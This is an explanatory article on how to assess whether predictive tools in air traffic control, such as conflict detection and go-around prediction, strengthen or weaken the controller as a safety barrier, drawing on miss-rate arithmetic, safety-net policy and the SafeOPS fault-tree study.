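# Predictive tools in air traffic control: how to tell whether they strengthen or weaken the controller as a safety barrier

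## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and which tools predict for them

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, on the ground and in the air, and keep traffic moving. They watch the traffic through a tower window or on a display, decide what each aircraft should do next, and instruct pilots, mostly by radio. Software now does some of the prediction by calculating where aircraft will be in one minute, in twenty minutes or later in the day. It displays the problems it finds to a controller or to a traffic manager, who regulates how much traffic reaches the controllers. A predictive tool, as the term is used here, forecasts what is likely to happen and may suggest a response, but does not act itself.

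An accurate forecast makes flying safer only if the controller sees it, trusts it the right amount and still does the rest of the job. Anyone assessing a predictive tool therefore needs to know what that job consists of.

### The work of keeping aircraft apart

There are three main types of controller, according to *How Air Traffic Control Works* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. Tower controllers handle the runways, the taxiways and the air close to the airport. Approach controllers handle departing and arriving flights, sometimes for several nearby airports. Area controllers, also called en-route controllers, handle flights at cruise. According to SKYbrary's *The Tower Controller*, tower controllers rely mostly on their own eyes, while the other two types work in operations rooms from a display of the traffic. The Belgian operator skeyes explains that approach controllers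 take over a flight shortly after take-off, area controllers take over near cruising altitude, and approach controllers later put arrivals into their final order before the tower receives them.

Area control centres divide their airspace into sectors. Two controllers often share a sector. The tactical controller talks to the pilots, while the planning controller examines flights before they arrive and agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how those flights will enter and leave.

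All of these controllers work to separation minima, the smallest distances the rules allow between two aircraft. Two aircraft need enough horizontal or vertical distance, but not both. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's order to controllers, generally requires three nautical miles horizontally around airports, five en route and ten above 60,000 feet. Aircraft lined up on final approach within ten miles of the runway may be as little as two and a half miles apart if, among other conditions, landing aircraft take an average of 50 seconds or less to clear the runway. A small aircraft landing behind a heavy one may need six miles because of the turbulence the heavy aircraft leaves. The vertical minimum is usually 1,000 feet, or 2,000 feet at cruising levels if either aircraft lacks approval for the smaller gap.

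A conflict is a predicted breach of these minima, and a loss of separation is an actual one. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at fifteen miles a minute, so a five-mile gap between them disappears in twenty seconds.

Detecting conflicts is harder than solving them. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* (2025) describes solving an identified conflict as fairly straightforward and sets out the search in steps. The controller first looks for aircraft at the same level, then discards the pairs that plainly cannot meet, then works out how close the remaining pairs will come. Suppose one aircraft is 100 miles from the point where two routes cross and flies at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. A second aircraft on the other route is 120 miles from the crossing but flies 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing, the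 second will be five miles behind and still gaining, so the controller has to act.

Conflicts are harder to predict when aircraft are climbing or descending. The controller must check every level from the present one to the final one, while the aircraft's speed over the ground changes as it climbs. Strong winds also make the estimates less reliable, and can make a Boeing 737 move faster over the ground than an Airbus A380. Controllers also miss conflicts because of an unusual aircraft in a routine flow, a hurried handover between shifts, or a second aircraft directly above or below the one they are looking at.

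These failures fit a pattern that the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) found typical of skilled operators in general. Controllers are weak at watching for rare events, projecting complicated flight paths in space and time, and holding information in short-term memory, and they tend to see what they expect to see. They are very good at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view, and the report judged them better than machines at creative problem solving. That judgement dates from 1998, but the weaknesses still explain why most tools for controllers detect conflicts and fewer propose solutions.

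### Layers of protection

Controllers sometimes miss conflicts, so aviation places several safeguards one behind another. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper from the United Nations aviation agency, divides these into strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Counting ground equipment and luck separately gives five layers.

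Five layers keep aircraft apart. The first is traffic planning, in which managers delay or reroute aircraft hours before a flight so that no sector receives more than its controllers can handle. The second is tactical control, in which controllers find and resolve conflicts one by one. The third is the ground safety nets, last-minute automatic warnings meant to work after normal control has failed. The fourth is the airborne collision avoidance system, which detects the transponders of nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. After the pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The fifth layer is chance. Two aircraft that have lost separation usually miss each other because an airliner is small and the sky is large, though modern navigation makes a miss less likely by holding aircraft to exactly the same lines.

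The ICAO paper states that collision avoidance must not depend on the equipment controllers use to provide separation, and that nobody may count collision avoidance when calculating whether separation is safe enough. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, has a similar rule in its guidelines for short-term conflict alert, the best-known ground safety net. Planners must ignore the alert when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can take. Both rules keep planners from relying on these backups to justify more traffic.

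The layers still share parts. Short-term conflict alert works only for aircraft whose transponders report their altitude, and the airborne system also needs transponders. The conflict alert also goes to the controller who overlooked the danger. EUROCONTROL warns that whatever caused the controller to miss the situation may also cause them to miss the alert or not understand why it was triggered.

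### The controller as a barrier

Safety analysts call the controller a barrier. A barrier is a function, performed by people or equipment, that stops a hazard from developing further towards an accident. SKYbrary's *Safety Function Maps (SAFMAPs)* (2025) explains EUROCONTROL's barrier models, in which separation assurance is the next barrier if conflict prevention fails, and collision avoidance by air traffic control is the next if separation assurance fails. Controllers work in all three.

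The barrier that a tool may strengthen or weaken is a series of tasks. The controller has to notice the situation, assess whether it is a real conflict, decide what to do, instruct the pilot, check the readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction, and then wait to see whether the aircraft turns or levels off. EUROCONTROL describes nearly the same sequence for the response to an alert and links it to a second sequence in the cockpit, where the crew must receive the instruction, accept it and set up the aircraft. Every step takes time and can fail.

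A tool can change each of the controller's tasks, including those it was not designed to affect. It can help with noticing by marking a pair of aircraft that the controller had overlooked. Some tools also dim flights. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, describes a conflict-detection tool that shades out flights according to preset criteria. This clears the screen but makes the dimmed aircraft harder to notice if the criteria are wrong. In assessing, a computed distance replaces an estimate by eye, which saves effort but removes a reason to study the geometry. Suggested solutions speed up the decision or narrow the options the controller considers.

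Predictive tools also affect the last two tasks, although the controller still does the speaking and listening. An earlier warning leaves more time to speak on a busy radio frequency, but a warning that appears during a readback competes with it for the controller's attention. A controller who is looking at something else may miss a pilot repeating the wrong level, and that error can cancel the benefit of a correct prediction.

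### The tools, by how far ahead they predict

| Tool | Typical look-ahead | Output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | Up to 2 minutes | Warning that identifies the aircraft involved | Daily use |
| Go-around prediction | Less than about 4 minutes | Likelihood that an aircraft will break off its landing | Research |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20 minutes; tactical versions usually up to 8 | Pairs of flights whose predicted paths come too close | Daily use |
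| Conflict resolution advice | Same as the detection tool behind it | Suggested heading, level or speed | Simple suggestions in some systems; fuller advice mostly in research |
| Arrival sequencing | Roughly half an hour | Landing order and target times | Daily use |
| Traffic-flow forecasting | Hours to weeks | Expected demand and congestion | Daily use |

Short-term conflict alert leaves the least time to act. EUROCONTROL asks for enough warning to cover every step from the controller's recognition of the alert to the aircraft's manoeuvre, but acknowledges that a sudden turn or climb may leave less. A longer look-ahead would give earlier warnings but also produce more alerts about situations that need no action. In the United States, a related tool monitors spacing on final approach and displays a cone as long as the required gap. The cone turns yellow 45 seconds before a predicted loss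 of separation and orange at 24 seconds, according to Verma, Tang and colleagues (2013) in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Detection Tool for Terminal Area*.

Medium-term conflict detection is part of normal control, not a safety net. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) describes a typical sequence in which the system finds a potential conflict and the planning controller assesses it. The planning controller then dismisses the conflict, changes the conditions under which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or passes the conflict to the tactical controller. A "what-if" function lets the controller test a different path before giving an instruction. The tactical version checks a pair of aircraft over a shorter period, usually when the controller asks.

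In the United States, medium-term detection is called "conflict probe". It also looks about 20 minutes ahead. The FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)* describes conflict detection as one of the services in the national en-route system. NATS (2017), Britain's national operator, says that iFACTS, the toolset its London area controllers have used since 2011, looks 18 minutes ahead. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report observing controllers in two British operations rooms and interviewing twelve. One recalled a tool that displayed potential conflicts, at least half of which were never conflicts, and described learning to weed them out.

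EUROCONTROL distinguishes safety nets from decision-support tools, which include medium-term detection. A safety net is meant only to increase safety and does not change how the controller works. Decision-support tools are also meant to improve capacity and efficiency, and may change how the controller works. NATS credits iFACTS with a 40 per cent increase in capacity in some sectors. Controllers may therefore handle more aircraft with the tool than without it, and a comparison of accident risk has to allow for that.

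Some tactical tools already in service go beyond detecting conflicts and can suggest a heading for one or both aircraft. Fuller resolution advice has appeared mainly in prototypes. The *Final Project Report* of a SESAR project specified aids that would help planning controllers resolve encounters 20 to 30 minutes ahead, and Verma and colleagues displayed suggested altitudes and speeds to recently retired controllers in a simulation. On the National Research Council's ten-step scale of automation, a tool that only advises is at step four or below. At step four the computer suggests one option, at step five it carries out that option if the human approves, and at step ten it acts without regard to the human.

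Arrival sequencing software estimates when each inbound flight will reach the runway, proposes a landing order, and shows how much time each flight should gain or lose. It affects separation indirectly, through the spacing of the flights that approach controllers receive. Flow forecasting acts earlier, on the number of aircraft that reach a sector, and is used mostly by traffic managers. The newest large example is the FAA's SMART system, which helps plan hours, days and even weeks ahead, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. In November 2026 the FAA announced SMART's expansion to all 22 US en-route centres, AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports.

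Go-around prediction differs from the other tools. A go-around is a landing that the pilots break off on final approach, after which the aircraft climbs away. It is a normal and safe manoeuvre, but the climbing aircraft may head towards one that has just taken off, and the tower controller then has little time to separate them. At 150 knots an aircraft flies the last ten miles in four minutes, so a forecast made over that stretch can give at most four minutes' warning. SafeOPS, a European research project, worked on such a forecast for tower controllers. As far as is publicly known, no tower yet relies on one in daily work.

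### Extrapolated paths and learned patterns

Most of the tools in daily use extrapolate. The simplest method, dead reckoning, assumes that an aircraft will keep its present speed, heading and rate of climb. The older US Conflict Alert relies mainly on this method. Dead reckoning predicts that an aircraft climbing towards an occupied level will pass through it, even if the aircraft has been instructed to stop 1,000 feet below. Verma and colleagues describe a research tool that adds the aircraft's intended route and altitude. In a computer comparison with a model of Conflict Alert, the tool cut false alerts from 20 an hour to 2 when it had the altitude information.

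Medium-term tools predict each flight's path from its current track and from sources such as the flight plan, the forecast wind and the performance of the aircraft type, and they update the path as the flight proceeds. Because errors grow with time, a tool may use a wider margin than the legal minimum separation to flag potential conflicts. The predictions also depend on the controller, because if an aircraft leaves its route to avoid a storm and nobody enters the change, the tool keeps predicting from the old route.

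For a learned tool, developers instead train a statistical model on records of past flights to find combinations of conditions that tended to precede an event. The tool then gives a probability that the event will happen. This method suits go-arounds because there is often no second path to extrapolate, as pilots break off when the approach is unstable, the wind has shifted or the runway is still occupied. It also suits traffic forecasting. NATS's *Machine learning, Artificial Intelligence and air traffic management* describes applying machine learning to historic data to forecast how traffic growth would affect each sector. A tool can also combine the two methods, for instance by predicting trajectories with climb rates learned from past flights.

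An engineer can often trace a trajectory tool's wrong prediction to a wrong input, and the controller can look at the two aircraft and judge whether the warning makes sense. A tool that gives the probability that an aircraft will go around offers much less to check. Its accuracy also depends on today's flights resembling the ones in its training records, so a new approach procedure or a different mix of airlines on the runway can make it less accurate even if the software has no fault.

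## What it means for a tool to strengthen or weaken the barrier

A predictive tool strengthens the controller as a barrier if fewer hazards get past the controller with the tool than without it, and weakens the barrier if more do. Controllers may work differently once they have the tool, so its accuracy alone can't show which effect it has. An assessor therefore has to compare how many hazards the controller misses with and without the tool.

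### The miss rate with and without the tool

The count covers events that the controller should notice, such as two aircraft on course to lose separation or, for a go-around predictor, a landing that the pilots are about to break off. The controller misses an event if they don't notice it in time to act.

Conflicts that a controller resolves early are hard to count afterwards because the aircraft never come close. Mehadhebi (2015), in *Identification of critical scenarios of risk*, describes a way to identify them at DSNA, the French air navigation provider. Analysts use software to delete one instruction from the recorded traffic and extrapolate the path the aircraft would have flown without it. If the aircraft would have passed too close to another, the controller had resolved a real conflict.

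Four quantities are enough to compare the two arrangements:

- h0 is the controller's miss rate without the tool.
- m is the share of real events that the tool misses.
- hs is the controller's miss rate when the tool is silent about a real event.
- ha is the controller's miss rate when the tool warns of a real event.

The tool misses a share m of the events, and the controller misses a fraction hs of those. The tool warns of the remaining 1 − m, and the controller still misses a fraction ha, perhaps because a warning appears during a busy exchange on the radio. Together these give:

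**miss rate with the tool = m·hs + (1 − m)·ha**

Detection improves only if this figure is below h0.

Suppose controllers without the tool miss 1% of events, the tool misses 5%, and controllers miss 0.1% of the events the tool warns them about. These numbers are made up for illustration. Out of 100,000 events, controllers alone would miss 1,000. With the tool, the number missed depends on how many of the 5,000 events without a warning the controllers catch themselves.

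| hs | Missed when the tool is silent (of 5,000) | Missed despite a warning (of 95,000) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| 10% | 500 | 95 | 595 |
| 18.1% | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 95 | 1,595 |

If controllers stay as watchful as before, the tool removes more than four fifths of the misses. Once hs exceeds about 18%, the barrier is weaker than it was without the tool, even though the tool still catches 95% of events.

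The break-even value of hs is (h0 − (1 − m)·ha) / m, so it depends heavily on m. If the tool missed 20% of events and nothing else changed, the barrier would weaken once hs passed 4.6%. If the tool missed only 1%, hs could rise to about 90% before the barrier weakened.

Controllers can therefore rely more on a more accurate tool before the barrier weakens, but the accuracy may also lead them to rely on it more. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) warns that controllers may come to rely on a safety net because it seems to always alert them in time. An assessor cannot work out hs from the tool's accuracy, so has to measure it in experiments where the tool gives no alert for real events.

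A tool can miss a real event even when its software is working. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2019-04* (2019), draft guidance from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, says providers should estimate both how much the changed system reduces existing risks when it works as intended and what happens when it malfunctions. A provider that studies only malfunctions may end up with a system that is reliable but does too little to reduce the risk of accidents.

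### Events that are hard for both the controller and the tool

The example becomes less favourable if the tool tends to miss the same events that people find difficult. If controllers working alone would miss 10% of the 5,000 events that the tool misses, those events account for 500 of their 1,000 misses. If they still miss 500 of those events when they have the tool, their total is 595 misses.

The table shows the same total for an hs of 10% whatever the cause. If controllers used to miss 1% of the events where the tool gives no warning, a rise to 10% is a sign of over-reliance, but if they always missed 10%, the tool has neither harmed nor helped detection there. An assessor therefore has to compare hs with unaided performance on the same events, not with the overall figure h0. The margin is also thinner when these events are hard, because hs has to rise only from 10% to 18.1% before the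 barrier gets worse. If controllers alone would miss 20% of these events, all 1,000 of their misses would occur where the tool gives no warning, so the tool could not improve detection.

Two controllers can miss the same conflict because they rely on the same data. Mehadhebi found an example while analysing a planned European system for exchanging flight data between control centres. The planning controller looks for conflicts using the level at which a flight will enter the sector, and the tactical controller may use the same level to filter out flights that seem irrelevant. If the level is wrong, the planning controller can overlook a conflict while the filter hides the aircraft from the tactical controller.

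A controller's slip can also keep the tool from giving an alarm in time. In 2009 DSNA ran a large trial in Toulouse in which controllers used an electronic system in place of paper strips. They forgot to enter up to 10% of their horizontal instructions and entered a wrong value less than 1% of the time. Analysts identified one especially dangerous kind of wrong entry, in which a controller tells a pilot to climb to 32,000 feet but enters 28,000 while another aircraft is flying level at 30,000. The system uses 28,000 feet as the top of the climb, so it gives no alarm until the first aircraft passes that level, which may be too late. DSNA's new system bases these alarms on the level the pilots select in the cockpit.

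Random samples of traffic may contain few such cases. An assessor who tests the tool on one set of ordinary conflicts and the controllers on another can get good values for m and h0 and still overestimate how well the two perform together.

### The separate risk from false alarms

The formula covers only real events, so it leaves out false alarms. They can still affect ha, since a controller who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a true one. Acting on a false alarm also carries its own risk.

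According to EUROCONTROL, a controller responding to a safety-net alert may order a manoeuvre outside the aircraft's normal limits, or the pilots may react to the instruction so sharply that they endanger the people on board. EUROCONTROL also leaves open how this affects the controller's handling of the other traffic. A predictive tool with a longer look-ahead usually leaves time for gentler manoeuvres, but an unnecessary turn or change of level can still put one aircraft in the way of another.

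To include false alarms in the illustrative example, take the case where hs is 10%, so that the tool prevents 405 misses. Suppose that half of its warnings are false, which adds 95,000 false alarms to the 95,000 true ones, and that controllers act on one false alarm in ten. They then give 9,500 unnecessary instructions. If more than about 4% of those instructions lead to a new conflict that the controller misses, the false alarms cause more misses than the tool prevents. An assessor needs to estimate the misses caused by false alarms separately, because a tool's designers can often reduce m by making the tool warn more readily, which produces more false alarms.

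### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the same work with the same traffic, but without the tool being assessed. EASA proposes that providers define this baseline by the operating environment, the systems and working methods in use before the change, and the rules that apply. EASA also says in the draft that an assessment valid in one environment may not be valid in another, so a result from a quiet sector may not hold in a busy one.

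The trial also has to use the staffing planned for the real operation. If two controllers share a sector today and one would work it alone with the tool, the trial needs to have one controller working alone. The provider would also need to compare that controller with today's pair, because the second person may be catching errors that the tool cannot detect.

Existing tools should stay on in both conditions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that controllers miss 3% of events with no tools, 1% with their current conflict detection, and 1.5% after a new product replaces it. The new product halves the miss rate compared with no tools, but raises it by half compared with the tools controllers already have.

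The existing tools also need the same settings. In one exercise of the Toulouse trial, controllers lost separation several times for no obvious reason. Mehadhebi traced the losses to a wrongly tuned arrival sequencing tool, which left the controllers to sort out a badly prepared stream of aircraft at the last minute. Without that finding, an observer might have blamed the new electronic system.

### Spending the safety gain on more traffic

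A provider that gains margin from a tool can keep it as extra safety or use it to handle more aircraft. NATS's iFACTS tool, for example, increased capacity by 40 per cent in some sectors.

Traffic-flow forecasting is one case where the stated benefits were capacity and punctuality. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Less waiting and fewer delays*, managers typically prevent overloads by holding flights on the ground, sometimes hours ahead, based on flight plans. Newer short-term measures are used later, when managers have a better idea of actual demand, and can include keeping a few flights lower or rerouting them slightly. The supporting tools detect "hotspots", where too much traffic is about to build up, and let managers test a response before applying it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Short-term air traffic flow capacity measures help ATM respond to imbalances* lists less delay,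 more punctual flights and better use of crowded airspace among the results.

Waiting for a better forecast before holding flights avoids unnecessary delays, but it can also remove the slack that protects controllers against some overloads nobody has predicted. If managers hold fewer flights and the tool then misses a hotspot, controllers may receive the excess traffic with little time to prevent an overload.

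More traffic also means more chances for a conflict. Increasing the number of aircraft in a sector by 40%, from 10 to 14, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 91. If conflicts rise in line with the number of pairs, they roughly double. Suppose the tool has cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.595%, as in the earlier example. The controllers would then miss about 20% more conflicts per hour, although each flight's risk of being in a missed conflict would fall by about 14%. Real sectors will differ, because route design affects how often aircraft meet and a heavier workload may raise the miss rate. A provider still has to state whether it is measuring safety per hour or per flight, since risk can rise by one measure and fall by the other.

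To separate these effects, the assessor needs the miss rate without the tool at today's traffic, with the tool at today's traffic, and with the tool at the planned future traffic. Comparing the first two isolates the tool's effect, and comparing the first and last gives the combined effect of the tool and the change in traffic.

Under EASA's draft, a provider may make a change to improve capacity or efficiency, but should state in advance what it expects for safety. It may promise to maintain the present level of safety or accept a loss up to a stated limit in return for those benefits. A provider can therefore introduce a tool for an acceptable reason and meet its own criterion even if the tool slightly weakens the barrier, but the assessor should still report the weakening.

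Individual controllers can also use up a safety gain without intending to. EUROCONTROL calls this risk compensation, where people act less cautiously because they feel better protected. A controller may think there is more time for a task than there is, especially in heavy traffic. The research EUROCONTROL cites comes from fields such as road safety and sport, so it gives a reason to test controllers for the effect but no estimate of its size.

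### Whether safety nets may be counted

Short-term conflict alert and the airborne collision avoidance system may still prevent an accident after the controller has missed a conflict. A provider could argue that a slightly weaker controller is acceptable because these systems will catch the additional conflicts the controller misses. Specialists have disagreed about whether a provider may rely on the systems in this way.

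EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission, which set safety requirements for the member states, at first did not let providers count safety nets when showing that their systems met the target level of safety, a limit on the acceptable rate of accidents. Brooker (2004), of Cranfield University, describes this policy in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk*, calling it wrong and arguing that it had no rational foundation.

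There is a good case for counting safety nets, because the target is a limit on accidents and working safety nets prevent some of them. A calculation that leaves them out overstates the risk of the system people fly in, and a provider gets no credit for improving its alerts.

The argument against counting safety nets towards a provider's safety target is that providers might then let more conflicts get past their controllers. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Nets* (2017) describes the nets as an additional margin on top of a service that is already safe, and says they can reduce risk by up to a factor of ten. A provider that counted the full reduction could let ten times as many conflicts through and still meet its target on paper, but the risk would be ten times the limit whenever the nets failed.

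EUROCONTROL replaced the policy in 2010 with a compromise. A safety net may now be one of several protections against a hazard, but never the only one. A provider that includes a net must show that it does not rely on it unduly and explain what happens when it fails. Once the system is in service, the provider may count the nets when it calculates the level of safety achieved. This goes part of the way towards Brooker's position, but the system must still be "tolerably safe" without the nets.

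The 2010 material is not entirely consistent. The policy allows a net to be part of a combination of protections, but according to the commentary printed with it, providers should not use nets as a means of mitigation at all, or cite a net as a reason to rate a hazard as less severe. Yet Mehadhebi assumed that short-term conflict alert would work when rating the scenario in which one wrong level defeats both controllers. EASA's 2019 draft also moves towards counting later protections, since it has providers estimate the chance that a hazard leads to an accident "considering the remaining mitigations".

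Under the 2010 policy, a provider that designates a predictive tool as a safety net is not allowed to rely on it for separation. If controllers instead use the tool in normal work, the provider may count its benefit but must also count the extra misses and false alarms.

In either case, the cautious course is to compare the two miss rates without counting on the safety nets behind the controller, and then check that the tool leaves those nets working. EASA's draft calls for this check and warns against new shared causes of failure. EUROCONTROL's guidelines allow short-term conflict alert to use the level the controller has entered. If a predictive tool uses the same entry, one typing error could suppress both warnings.

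## Mapping the tool onto a model of the barriers

Before measuring anything, an assessor has to work out which of the controller's tasks the tool could affect. A barrier model helps by setting out what has to go wrong before one type of accident can happen. The assessor marks each point in the model where the tool could make a failure more or less likely. Projects in the SESAR research programme generally use EUROCONTROL's Accident-Incident Model (AIM).

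### How the Accident-Incident Model works

AIM consists of separate diagrams, called templates, for different types of accident. According to *D3.1 Risk framework* (Humm and Abate, 2021), the 2020 release has 17 templates. Each template runs upwards from normal operations to the accident, and its central column alternates between precursors and barriers. A precursor is a hazardous situation that can lead to the accident, such as two aircraft using the same runway at once. If the next barrier fails, the situation develops into the precursor above.

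*Development of a Safety Performance Evaluation Process and Supporting Tool* (Dobroslavić, 2020) lists the model's values for runway collisions. Runway conflicts occur about 7 times per million flight hours. Controllers fail to resolve 21% of them, which leaves 1.5 imminent collisions. Pilots and drivers fail to avoid 3% of those, which leaves 0.045. The last step is chance, which the model calls a circumstantial factor. The aircraft or vehicles involved are on course to hit each other in only 40% of the remaining cases, which leaves 0.018 collisions per million flight hours, or about one in 56 million hours.

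Analysts usually work out a barrier's failure rate from the precursors on either side of it. Here they divide the 1.5 imminent collisions by the 7 conflicts to get 21%.

Beneath each barrier is a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways the barrier can fail. The branches are contributing factors, which analysts keep dividing until they reach the lowest level, called base events. *D3.2 Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) describes the tree for runway management, the barrier that should prevent a wrong clearance to cross the runway, take off or land. This barrier can fail because the controller has wrong information, misjudges the situation despite good information, or fails to coordinate with pilots and drivers. Factors further down the tree include equipment failures, such as missing surveillance data, and human errors, such as poor use of surveillance data.

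### The arithmetic of AND and OR gates

Gates join the branches of the tree. Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if everything below it fails, so analysts multiply the failure probabilities. Under an OR gate, a single failure is enough. Everything below has to succeed to prevent the event above, so analysts multiply the success probabilities and subtract the result from 1. For two branches with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂:

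**AND gate: p₁ × p₂**

**OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)**

Here is a small tree for a wrong runway clearance, with invented numbers:

- Someone carries out a wrong clearance (AND)
  - The pilot or driver does not notice the error: 10%
  - The controller gives a wrong clearance (OR)
    - The controller has wrong information: 0.1%
    - The controller misjudges the situation: 0.2%

The OR gate gives 1 − (0.999 × 0.998), or just under 0.3%. Multiplying by 10% at the AND gate gives 0.03%, or three wrong clearances carried out per 10,000.

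A predictive tool that misleads the controller 0.05% of the time would add a third branch under the OR gate and raise the final figure to 0.035%. But the tool also gives the controller more time to think. If this halves misjudgements to 0.1%, the final figure drops to 0.025%, a sixth lower than without the tool. An assessor who counted only the benefit or only the new error would get the wrong figure.

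In SESAR projects, experts estimate the percentage by which a new system changes each element, allow for traffic growth, and recalculate the accident rate. Dobroslavić reports that when several new systems affected the same barrier, analysts used to add up their benefits, so an error caught by two tools could be counted twice. She tried correcting for such overlaps in eight combinations of systems. The corrections changed the calculated overall runway-collision risk by less than 1%, but they also relied on expert judgement.

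### Safety Function Maps

EUROCONTROL's Safety Function Maps follow the same logic but show it by position. Blajev (2025) explains in *SAFMAP Models* that functions placed side by side must all work, while functions stacked vertically back each other up. A pilot has to act on a collision-avoidance instruction both promptly and correctly, so those two functions are side by side. The normal radio frequency, the data link and emergency communication are stacked because the controller needs only one of them to reach the aircraft.

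The maps describe functions in words and give no failure rates. Analysts use them mainly to sort real incidents by the barriers that failed or held, as in EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study Low Level Go Around* (2019). The maps also don't specify who or what performs each function. For example, a conflict-detection tool, a colleague or the controller's own scan of the screen can prevent the controller from overlooking a conflicting aircraft when giving an instruction. The maps therefore help an assessor see which human task a tool duplicates, while AIM is better suited to estimating how much a change in that task matters.

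### How SafeOPS used the model

The Technical University of Munich coordinated SafeOPS, the go-around prediction project, which ran in 2021 and 2022. Its machine-learning tool uses flight and weather data, and the project aimed in part to find out how the tool's warnings to tower controllers would change the risk.

Humm and Abate chose seven models already used in aviation from a database of more than 800 safety methods and compared them against twelve criteria. Only AIM met all twelve. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, for example, focuses on how parts of a system depend on each other, but it does not quantify risk, and nobody had yet used it to model every aspect of an approach. AIM also has weaknesses. Some of its failure rates are estimates and others are missing, and Humm and Abate found no information on how to model predictions given to controllers in real time.

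Abate and Humm treated the go-around as a barrier, not an incident, because pilots use it to avoid a worse outcome such as landing on an occupied runway. If analysts counted go-arounds as incidents, a tool that discouraged pilots from going around would seem to improve safety. Pilots already go around on only 5 to 10% of unstable approaches, according to figures that Humm and Abate cite, and landing from an unstable approach carries a higher risk of running off the runway.

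After workshops with controllers, the team chose five types of accident and looked for the elements that a go-around warning could affect.

| Accident type | What the warning could affect | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Runway collision | The controller's information and assessment of the situation | A runway clearance based on a wrong prediction |
| Mid-air collision on final approach | The controller's picture of the traffic, time to act and instructions to pilots | Less readiness for a go-around when the tool is silent |
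| Wake turbulence on final approach | Time to compare aircraft types and plan spacing | None identified |
| Flight into terrain | Headings and levels given under time pressure | None identified |
| Running off the runway | The decision to cancel a take-off | Pilots brake too late and leave the runway |

For most of these accidents, the team marked existing elements in AIM that extra time or awareness should improve. In the runway-collision tree, Abate and Humm also added "misleading go-around prediction" to the ways a controller can have inadequate information, and split misjudgement into errors caused by a prediction and all other errors. They drew a new tree for aircraft that run off the runway because AIM covered this accident only for landings, and they were concerned about a controller cancelling a take-off to keep two aircraft from being in the air together.

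### From a false prediction to a blocked runway

Abate and Humm trace one harmful path through the runway-collision tree. It starts with an aircraft four to six nautical miles from the runway, or roughly two minutes from landing. The tool wrongly predicts a go-around, and the controller's display shows the aircraft in orange with the label "GA". This misleading prediction is the new base event.

The controller now expects the runway to stay free and plans the traffic accordingly. This incorrect assessment, caused by the prediction, is the second new event. The controller then clears a waiting vehicle to cross. The tree has an AND gate here, so the barrier fails only if the driver also accepts the clearance and enters the runway. The aircraft then continues its approach and lands while the vehicle is still crossing.

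This is a runway conflict, and the remaining barriers are the controller's last-minute intervention and avoiding action by the pilot or driver. At the average rates that Dobroslavić lists, about one such conflict in 400 would end in a collision.

The controllers thought this path very unlikely. If they had cleared the aircraft to land, clearing anyone else onto the runway would break the rules. If the aircraft was close but not yet cleared, allowing the crossing would break two principles of their training, "never base control on assumption" and "never clear a potential conflict". If it was far enough away, a controller might allow the crossing and clear the landing later, but they could do the same without the tool.

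These are good reasons to expect few such errors, but controllers already make errors of this kind despite the same rules. In the AIM figures, they mishandle 0.0023% of runway crossings, or about one in 43,000. An assessor needs to know whether the orange label would raise that rate, and a controller might never notice even if it doubled.

### How controllers rated the effects

The team presented its draft trees at two workshops, held at different airports, in April and May 2022. Four controllers took part according to the main text, and five according to the appendix. The controllers agreed that the trees covered the relevant effects. They also expected a warning to draw their attention to the approaching aircraft and give them more time to plan.

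That time could be valuable because pilots are busy during a go-around and may not report it for several tens of seconds. With a warning, the controller can tell a departing aircraft to climb straight ahead, or hold it on the ground.

Two other controllers then read a report on the results and filled in a questionnaire. On the 1–7 scales for distraction and being misled, 1 meant "not at all". On the other scales, 4 meant no change and higher scores meant an improvement.

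| Effect of the warning | Scores |
|---|---|
| Distraction from more urgent tasks | 2 and 3 for runway management |
| Being misled | 1 and 2 for runway management |
| Situation awareness | 5 from both for separation, a minor increase |
| Available time | 3 from one controller for all five accident types, a minor reduction; the other expected more time |
| Support in the task | 5 and 6 for avoiding wake turbulence; 4 and 5 for avoiding terrain |

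One controller explained how predicting go-arounds would help with wake turbulence. Allowing for a go-around on every approach would require very large gaps whenever a heavy aircraft departed ahead of a lighter one, so controllers plan to order an immediate turn if a go-around happens. When it happens in the last two miles, the aircraft often has to turn or climb steeply. If the prediction were almost certain, the controller could hold the heavy aircraft on the ground instead.

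Abate and Humm conclude that the benefits would be minor to moderate and the harms highly unlikely. Moens, Humm and colleagues also call the harms highly unlikely in *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions*, a short summary of the work. They name better awareness and more time to plan as the main benefits.

### How much the ratings can show

Two questionnaires are very little evidence. The workshop answers add some support, since all five controllers who were asked said they would always prepare for a go-around, whatever the tool indicated. But even if 45% of all controllers would sometimes fail to prepare, about one in twenty random groups of five would include none of them. The two controllers who filled in the questionnaires had also just read the team's account of the expected benefits, which may have influenced their scores.

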